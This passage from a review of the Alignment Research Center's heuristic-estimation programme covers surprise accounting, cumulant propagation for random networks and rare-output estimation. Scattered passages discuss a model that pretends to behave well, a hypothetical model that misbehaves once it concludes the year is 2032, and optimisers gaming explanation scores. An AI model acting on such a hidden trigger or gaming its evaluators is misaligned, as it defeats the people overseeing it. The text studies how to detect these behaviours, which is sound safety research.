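For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. If someone later finds a connection between them, we revise the estimate.

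Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over the numbers below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But they aren't independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. It is also more likely than a random number to be divisible by 3, 5 or any given larger prime, which lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

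Only one pair of primes differs by 1, namely 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Yet the same rule again predicts about 6,250 such pairs below a million, and infinitely many overall with a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an estimate cover only chance variation, not the possibility that everyone has overlooked a connection, so even a probability of 1 can be revised.

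To make this reasoning precise, they propose looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six conditions that a good estimator should meet, including that its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, that its estimate should not be negative if given a proof that the quantity isn't, and that repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that met all six. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied such conditions for simple logical circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator that could predict that its guesses were usually 10 too low should already have raised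 them by 10.

These estimates can involve running a few cases, but they use the results differently from sampling. ARC's Mike Winer gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He considers a function that equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. He asks what its average is over all the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion.

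Suppose the values at 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimated average of 40/1,000 = 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. Winer's estimator is based on the assumption that the values are +1 and −1 equally often and unrelated to one another. The 1,000 known values then give no information about the rest, which should add up to roughly zero, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows, but not that the values are unrelated, and Winer acknowledges that an estimator built on a false assumption could perform terribly.

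### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates its approach with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates whose inputs and outputs are either TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input.

The circuit has eight inputs. Its top half combines them in pairs through four gates, then combines the results through two more gates, and then a seventh. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same eight inputs. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The other 14 gates are a mixture of AND and OR, with NOT gates on some of the connections. They look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of input values.

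To measure how well an explanation accounts for this, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The total for an explanation is

bits spent on the explanation + bits of surprise left.

The first number is how many coincidences in the circuit the explanation describes. The second is how unlikely the behaviour would still be if nothing else about the circuit were special. A lower total means a better explanation.

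| What the explanation includes | Estimated chance of TRUE on each input | Bits spent | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 78.125% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip that came up TRUE, so the total is 256 bits, one for each case in an exhaustive check.

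An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four. Noticing that the final gate is OR rather than AND adds 1 bit of surprise, because the two were equally likely. Each TRUE output then has log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise, so 256 of them have 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Each connection in the top half has a matching one in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, so the matching gates receive opposite values. In later layers, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. There are 15 pairs, counting the two connections into the final gate, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits.

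The opposite values in the first layer have a correlation of −1. If two matching gates are of different types, one AND and one OR, the correlation passes through them unchanged. If they are of the same type, it disappears on average. This explanation leaves out the gate types, so the correlation halves at each of the three layers and reaches −1/8 at the final gate. That gate outputs FALSE only if both halves of the circuit do. The chance of this drops from 1/4 to 1/4 × 7/8, or about 22%, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. The pattern therefore saves about 15.08 bits but uses 15, a net saving of only about 0.08 bits.

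The improvement comes with the last observation: wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this for seven pairs of gates costs 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws,

NOT (a AND b) = (NOT a) OR (NOT b),

and the same holds with AND and OR exchanged. So matching gates that receive opposite values also produce opposite values. This carries through all three layers, and the final gate always receives one TRUE and one FALSE. It must output TRUE, and no surprise remains.

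### Why only the last explanation is a proof

A smaller circuit with two inputs, a and b, shows why the middle explanations don't prove that the output is always TRUE. Its top half is a AND b. If the bottom half follows the full pattern, it is (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. If the bottom half is instead (NOT a) AND (NOT b), the final gate is still OR and the NOT gates still follow the pattern, but when a is TRUE and b is FALSE, both halves are FALSE and so is the output. Both circuits fit the first two observations, so these observations only make it more likely that the output is always TRUE.

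The last explanation is a proof because every step from the pattern to the output is a logical deduction. An explanation can have no bits left without being a proof. The estimate for primes that differ by 1 also gave a probability of 1, but it relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. The best explanation doesn't have to be a proof either. ARC mentions cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that treating the output as random is probably the best anyone can do.

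ARC knows that this circuit has no more structure to find, because it chose the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its negation. The 23 bits correspond to the choices this construction fixed. Entirely random choices would have matched the pattern about once in 8 million tries.

The bits used for an explanation are similar to the length of a proof, and the bits left are similar to the looseness of its bound. Proof length and tightness have no common unit, so it is unclear whether a longer proof with a tighter bound is better than a shorter proof with a looser one. Surprise accounting measures the counterparts of both in bits, so we can rank any two explanations by their totals. The bits are easy to count here because every choice had two equally likely options. It is much less obvious how many bits to count for a regularity in thousands of learned weights.

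### The transformer again, with estimated errors

ARC has also applied its approach to transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, studied a version that receives ten numbers from a range of 64. According to ARC, his calculation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

A proof about the first section's linear function has to allow for its 10,000 small weights contributing their worst-case total of 100, but we can instead estimate the total as 0 by presuming that the inputs are unrelated. The cubic proof similarly allows for the worst case when it combines the worst wrong answers for different tokens.

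ARC reports that Wu's estimates come much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds do. For networks that choose among ten numbers, each with 64 possible values, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.4%, whereas sampling gave 99.88%. Wu's estimates can't be compared directly with these figures, because he measured "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and considered only inputs with ten different numbers. There are about 5.5 × 10^17 such inputs, just under half of all possible sequences.

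Leaving out repeated numbers probably makes the task easier. In the four-number network, three copies of 49 reduced the attention on a single 50 to 53%. If all four numbers are different, the largest receives at least about 71%, based on the average attention scores. Sampling would estimate the accuracy of such a network very well, so Wu's result is mainly a test of the method. Christiano and colleagues see a larger potential benefit for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, but an analyst who understands what causes the event might do it with a short calculation.

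### What an estimate can miss

An overlooked connection makes a proof's bound weak, but it can make an estimate wrong. Christiano and colleagues show this with a circuit in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. Treating them as independent gives

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64,

or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and therefore agree more often than independent gates would.

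In safety work, an estimate that is too low would be more serious. Suppose a network causes harm only if two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in a million. The presumption of independence gives a risk of one in a trillion. If the signals always come on together, the real risk is one in a million, which is a million times the estimate.

Even correct arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, and we start by estimating their sum as 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who deliberately looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

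Structure that someone has hidden on purpose is harder still. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique would rewrite any program so that no efficient observer could learn anything from the finished code beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. A proof would probably do no better than an estimate, but its bound would be visibly vacuous. An estimator could still return a precise and reassuring number.

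ARC's proposed solution is to monitor the network throughout training and record each structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. The estimator would then use these records as advice. According to Winer, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in this way. ARC's earlier *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

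The plan relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. If a mathematical fact looks surprising, there should be a reason for it, and in the right formal language that reason should not be much longer than the fact itself. An estimator that fails could then always be fixed, at least in principle. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts this in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). His main counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which predicts that for every size divisible by four there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues found no simple argument for it.

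### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi worries most about networks that learn from real data. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training text. They appeared together because of American political history, which can't be found in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to include the connection as a brute fact. But if an explanation can include any brute fact, it could also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and then it would be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

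Explaining too much is also a problem. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search for the best explanation could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search properly. He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at roughly zero, while his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

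Neither problem arises for the eight-input circuit, because there is nothing to account for beyond its inputs and gates. Matolcsi considers such tasks a reasonable warm-up but fears that they avoid the hardest questions. After about three months at ARC, Vaintrob (2025) reached a similar verdict in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*. He thought highly of much of the concrete research but was not convinced by the underlying plan to combine statistical arguments and logical deduction in a single language.

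ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections. In a 2026 comment on the first post, an ARC member wrote that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. It accepts facts without explanation only if they are about the data, and these should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very few of a model's parameters, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts would not include it.

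The commenter also drops the idea of choosing which behaviours to explain. ARC now hopes for one explanation of the whole network, with about as many parameters as the network has, and an estimator that would handle minor details and become more accurate with more computation. This answers Matolcsi's objection in principle, but it makes the plan more ambitious, as the commenter acknowledged. ARC still finds some models hard to explain even in *AlgZoo*, its collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

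### Proof as a target that is hard to game

Gross gave Filan a reason to prefer proofs even if no one can prove anything about a large model soon. People will probably want to automate interpretability by training a powerful AI system to produce explanations, and such a system will exploit any weakness in how they score its work. Gross mentioned an OpenAI project in which one language model described another's neurons, and asked how far anyone could trust the descriptions. A proof is safer to reward because a false explanation can't produce a false bound, and anyone can grade a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound.

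Surprise accounting is also meant to be a target for automated search. In its post, ARC suggests adjusting an explanation by gradient descent to minimise its total surprise. A strong optimiser might then find arguments that lower the total without describing the network correctly. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that accepts good arguments and rejects spurious ones even when someone is trying to mislead it, but left finding one as an open problem.

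Gross agrees with ARC about where proofs have most trouble. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a network can use them for separate purposes with little interference. For 10,000 such vectors in 1,000 dimensions, an estimator can assume they are unrelated and estimate the typical overlap between two of them as 1/√1,000, or about 3%. Proving a bound on the largest overlap directly means checking about 50 million pairs, and Gross said that a general shortcut would require solving open problems in computer science. He suggested changing the networks instead, so that their parts avoid interference by design rather than by luck, and said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list heuristic arguments, fine-tuning and sampling as other possible ways to deal with the interference.

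## Random networks: computing the average output without running inputs

ARC had no fixed standard for judging its estimates for the Boolean circuit and the largest-of-ten transformer. In 2025 it adopted the standard that an estimate deduced from the weights should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC has since met this standard, but only for some untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights are random numbers, as they are before training.

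Each network has n inputs, several hidden layers of n ReLU neurons each, and n outputs. Its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs are also independent Gaussian numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs from the weights of one particular network.

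Much of the theory of random networks averages over the weights instead of the inputs, which would not help here. Positive and negative weights are equally likely in the last layer, so the average output over all such networks is exactly 0, but a single network's average output over its inputs is usually nonzero.

### An exact case, and where it stops

Take a neuron with two inputs and weights 3 and 4. Its weighted sum, z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, is also Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. ReLU keeps the positive half of the values and turns the rest into 0, so the neuron's average output is half the average size of z:

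½ · 5 · √(2/π) = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Sampling would take about 85,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

This works for any network with one hidden layer. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so its average is the same weighted sum of their averages, even if the neurons depend on one another.

A second hidden layer applies ReLU to sums of numbers that are no longer Gaussian. Suppose the first layer has another neuron, with weights 4 and −3. Its weighted sum also has a standard deviation of 5 and is independent of the first neuron's sum because 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. A neuron in the second layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU. Each first-layer output has a variance of 8.52, so the difference has mean 0, variance 17.04 and standard deviation 4.13. If the difference were Gaussian, the second-layer neuron's average output would be 4.13/√(2π), or 1.65, but the true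 average is 1.41.

The Gaussian guess is 17% too high because the difference doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution. For a quarter of all inputs, both first-layer neurons return 0, so the difference is exactly 0, which almost never happens with a Gaussian.

The guess is more accurate in wider networks, because a sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. If the second-layer neuron combined 100 independent pairs like this one, the guess would be only about 0.05% too high. In a real network, though, the neurons in a layer share inputs, so they are not quite independent, and the errors pass on to later layers. Wu and colleagues therefore track the largest departures from a Gaussian.

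### Cumulants

They describe these departures with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a set of random quantities. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is their covariance. A third-order cumulant, κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances do not account for. Higher orders continue the pattern. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

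For example, let X and Y be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariance between each pair is 0. But XYZ always equals 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. If we kept only the covariances, we would treat all three as independent.

In the two-neuron example, the difference has a positive fourth-order cumulant. Including it lowers the estimate from 1.65 to 1.56, about a third of the way to the true value. With so few neurons, cumulants above the fourth order also matter.

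### Cumulant propagation

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, and Wu and colleagues trace the practice of passing means and variances through a neural network back to at least 1999. The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and then works through the network:

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
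2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each set of ReLUs, estimate the cumulants of the outputs from those of the weighted sums.
4. At the end, return the means.

The effect of the weights is easy to calculate. If a layer's outputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and W is the next weight matrix, the new means are Wμ and the new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ. For example, if two activations have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, then 3 times the first plus 4 times the second has a variance of 9 + 16 + 2·3·4·0.5 = 37. Cumulants of order k transform in the same way, with k copies of W. This step adds no error of its own, but it takes a lot of computation because n activations have n^k cumulants of order k.

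ReLU is harder because the exact mean of its output depends on the whole distribution of its input. The algorithm replaces ReLU with the first few terms of a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that fits best where a Gaussian input is most likely to fall. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, it begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

This approximation is off by at most 0.2 between −2 and 2. The algorithm fits a separate expansion for each neuron, using its estimates of the mean and variance of the neuron's input. Polynomials are useful because an exact formula gives the cumulants of powers of several quantities in terms of the cumulants of the quantities themselves. The algorithm keeps the terms of this formula that matter most in a wide network.

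For K = 2, the covariance of two different neurons after ReLU is approximately their covariance before ReLU, multiplied by the probability that the first neuron is active and by the probability that the second is active.

### When the same neuron appears twice

This shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself. Suppose two Gaussian inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ. After ReLU, their covariance is

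0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a layer of 256 neurons, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about ±1/16, and the first term is within about 2% of the total. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term gives a variance of 0.25, which is 27% below the true value of 0.341. Making the network wider does not reduce this error.

Calculating the variance directly solves this. The average of ReLU(z)² is 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.159, gives a variance of 0.341. Wu and colleagues extend this to higher orders by expanding powers of ReLU whenever a neuron appears more than once, and call the resulting quantities power cumulants. If K is odd, they also track one extra number that sums up the largest cumulants of the next order. For K = 1 this is the total variance of the layer, so the simplest version of the algorithm tracks n means and a single variance.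 It would produce the estimate of 1.65 in the example.

When Wu and colleagues removed these adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider, and the algorithm performed worse than sampling.

### Choosing the maximum order

The algorithm mostly treats cumulants above order K as zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs of quantities to larger groups. This is usually a good approximation in a wide random network, because higher-order cumulants tend to be smaller. Each increase in K reduces the squared error by a factor of about n, but requires more computation.

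| K | Entries in the largest table at width 256 | Squared error falls as | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1/n | n² | n² |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The table leaves out constant factors and the effect of depth. The factorised version gives the same answer as the basic one but stores the largest table in compressed form, which saves a factor of n when K is at least 3.

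For a target squared error of ε², the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so the total is of order n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that the factorised version needs only n/ε². If the target is 1/n², for example, sampling takes n² runs and n⁴ operations, while cumulant propagation uses K = 2 and takes n³ operations.

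The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a target error of about 1/n² or smaller. For larger errors, Wu and colleagues prove only that the basic version matches sampling up to a constant factor. Their proofs also cover only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, though they believe that more work would extend the proofs.

This theorem bounds the average squared error over random draws of the weights, so it guarantees less about an individual network than the proofs in earlier sections do. The algorithm's estimate for any one network has no guaranteed accuracy, and it could be far off if the weights happen to be unusual.

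### Results at width 256

The experiments used five random ReLU networks in each setting, with up to 256 neurons per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find its true average output. They divided the squared error by the variance of a single run, so sampling with N runs gives a normalized error of exactly 1/N.

At width 256, the advantage over sampling depended heavily on depth:

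- With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations.
- With 4, they did about 10 to 100 times better.
- With 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results were similar when the networks used GELU or tanh as the activation function instead of ReLU.

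The estimate gets less accurate with depth because each layer adds error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and the measured errors roughly follow this pattern in deeper networks. When K is 4, going from 2 layers to 8 multiplies the bound by 4⁴ = 256. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In a wide enough network, the method would regain its advantage over sampling, but in narrow networks a higher K can make the estimate worse.

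The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the algorithm does less well on running time. It was still faster than sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers but was often slower in deeper ones. The researchers' program spends most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. It also does redundant work that better software could avoid and that the operation counts leave out. The thousandfold gain is therefore a fair measure of the method, but not yet of the speed of any available program.

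### Rare events

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input is above 3. They used networks of width 256 with three layers of ReLUs before the threshold. With K set to 3, the method took about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs.

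Sampling 5,695 inputs is almost useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/5,695. If an event happens once in 569,500 inputs, 99 tests out of 100 would miss it and give an estimate of 0. In the remaining test, one run would typically produce the event, and the estimate would be a hundred times too high. The root-mean-square error is then about ten times the true probability, so always guessing 0 would be more accurate.

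At that probability, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. It continued to beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, where N is the equivalent number of runs. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing 0.

The third-order cumulants explain much of this success. One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input by sampling, then treated that input as Gaussian. It did worse than a similar method that also estimated the third-order cumulant by sampling, and cumulant propagation did better than both.

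Small departures from a Gaussian matter more the further out in the tail an event lies. A Gaussian exceeds its mean by more than 3 standard deviations with probability 0.135%. Making the distribution slightly lopsided, with a skewness of 0.1, raises that to about 0.19%. At 5 standard deviations, the same skewness roughly triples the probability. This also suggests why a method that stops at order 3 eventually fails.

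### Training on the estimate

Ordinary training runs a network on sampled inputs, measures its loss (a score for how badly it did) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Cumulant propagation estimates the average loss, and this estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a program can adjust the weights to reduce the estimate instead.

Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was a random network with 16 neurons per layer, and the student had 8. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

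E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

Cumulant propagation with K = 2 estimates all of these in a single pass through both networks side by side. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on the same computing budget.

The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the method's guarantees apply to random weights, and the student's weights are no longer random once training has begun. Second, the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic and may accumulate, while sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel.

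ARC hopes that such training will eventually prevent rare disasters. If a dangerous output is rare enough, ordinary training may never sample it, in which case nothing pushes the weights away from it. Training on an estimate that includes the output's probability could push the weights away from it even if it never occurs during training. The distillation experiment did not test this, since it included no rare or dangerous event.

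### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes the result for random networks is one case of a general rule, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. Informally, the principle is that if you can estimate something by sampling, you can estimate it at least as well by reasoning from the structure of the computation.

The first version of the principle says that every architecture has an estimator that works for all possible weights, provided someone also supplies a suitable explanation of those weights. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights but not much longer. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

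- It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. ARC's Mike Winer describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot conclude from this that they do so in general. It may still run some inputs, as in Winer's prime-factor example, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about other inputs.

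An example from ARC shows why this might be enough to match sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple analysis gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share the same inputs, an estimator given that explanation can correct for it.

Perhaps instead only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, for no particular reason. An estimator that knows which bits matter can still find the percentage exactly by running all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only half of them, it can assume that half of the remaining cases give 1. By a simple calculation, its expected squared error is about a quarter of that from 512 random samples.

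Larger gains are possible when there is more structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to observe the catastrophe once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent.

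### The explanation as advice

Under the first version of the principle, an explanation could simply state the correct answer for the estimator to repeat. ARC's revised version prevents this by giving the network a second input, called a context. The estimator must then estimate the average output for a context chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. A 100-bit context has 2^100 possible values, so a short explanation can't list the answer for each one.

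ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. Only the estimator has to use them, so an explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC now says that explaining a trained model amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss. By contrast, people worked out the explanations behind the largest-of-four and modular addition proofs by studying the weights.

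The estimator also does not have to check that its advice is true, so false advice can make its answer wrong. ARC accepts this because a second program would produce the advice while monitoring training, as in the plan described earlier. The guarantee would then cover the training process and the second program together, on average over their random choices. ARC estimates that checking the advice would require multiplying the allowed running time by the number of weights, which would be impractical for a large model.

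In this "train and explain" version, finding the explanation may take about as long as training the network. ARC would consider doubling the computation used for training well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

### Why it remains a conjecture

Nobody has proved the principle, and it can't be stated completely in mathematical terms until "mechanistic" is defined. The evidence so far consists of particular cases. Besides random networks, ARC reports methods that compete with sampling at estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of many random planes, the chance that random true-or-false values satisfy a random logical formula, and a quantity called the permanent for matrices of random +1s and −1s.

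All of these problems are random, so they have little structure to explain, and the explanation given to the estimator can be empty. They therefore test how well the estimator calculates, but not whether anyone can give it a useful explanation. Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows, or as the required error shrinks while the width stays fixed.

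The general claim is very strong. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that some form of the no-coincidence principle very likely holds for neural networks, which would mean that explanations exist. But he thinks that finding an explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the phenomenon it explains. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

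### From random weights to trained ones

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the research plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the advice after each small change that training makes to the weights.

Cumulant propagation does not carry over directly to trained networks. In a random network the algorithm can safely drop cumulants above order K, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important. For example, a group of neurons might interact like the two coins and their product, with a relationship that does not appear in the means and covariances but determines the output. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the advice would have to specify which ones to track.

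The theorem about accuracy doesn't apply once the weights stop being random, but the method may still have some success with trained networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues used a version limited to means and covariances in 2022 to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

One idea is to find a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, and then treat the weights as a typical draw from it. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. A short description of the weights would then give little information about what the network computes afterwards.

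In 2025, ARC described its most concrete attempt, which is for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights. The method treats the network as a high-degree polynomial in its inputs. The advice supplies the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes a program could learn alongside training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. ARC can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes.

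ARC's list of research posts includes later work on averages of random products but no extension of the random-network method to trained networks. ARC has also invited outsiders to compete with its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, again on random networks. ARC's partner AIcrowd, which runs the contest, says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

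## Trained language models: rare outputs and the cost of finding an explanation

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs. An analyst who knew this structure in a trained model could study each condition separately, using about a million runs for each, or three million in total.

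Three million runs, a million for each condition, would give only a rough estimate. A million runs produce a one-in-a-million condition once on average, but 37% of the time they don't produce it at all, and an estimate of zero for any condition makes the whole product zero. With 100 million runs for each condition, the typical error in the product would be about 17%, and the total would be 300 million runs instead of 10^18.

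It is harder to justify assuming that the conditions are independent. If two conditions always occurred together, tests would soon reveal it. But suppose that each holds on one input in a million, and that the second holds in a thousandth of the cases where the first does. Both then hold on one input in a billion, which is 1,000 times as often as if they were independent, and 300 million test runs would probably include no such input.

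The evidence for independence has to come from the weights and from the way the inputs are generated. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it forged news articles, but a capable model might notice something wrong, such as an implausible president. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right, then looking inside the model for the neurons that check them. If three neurons each respond to a different detail, and the testers drew those details independently, the neurons fire independently. The argument fails if attention mixes the details before they reach the neurons, so an analyst would have to rule that out too.

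### Tokens that almost never come first

Nobody has yet found such a structure in a language model and used it to estimate a real danger. Wu and Hilton (2024) address a simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate how often a small language model gives its highest logit to one particular token (a word or piece of a word).

Wu and Hilton studied three transformers with one, two and four layers, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and trained on web text and computer code. They wrote eight recipes for generating random text between 21 and 34 tokens long. One produces hexadecimal digits, another produces English words, and a third begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters. Each token is drawn independently, so most of the texts are nonsense.

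For each model and recipe, they ran about 4.3 billion texts and counted how often each token ranked first. They then picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods under test were limited to about 65,536 runs per token, too few for most of these tokens to rank first even once under ordinary sampling. The counts only approximate the true probabilities. A one-in-a-billion token ranks first only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability could easily be wrong by half.

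### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. Suppose a failure requires two particular tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, so that it happens once in a million inputs. If we raise both probabilities to 1/2, a quarter of the sampled inputs fail. Each failing input is now 250,000 times as likely as before, so we count it as 1/250,000 of a failure. The estimate is 1/4 × 1/250,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

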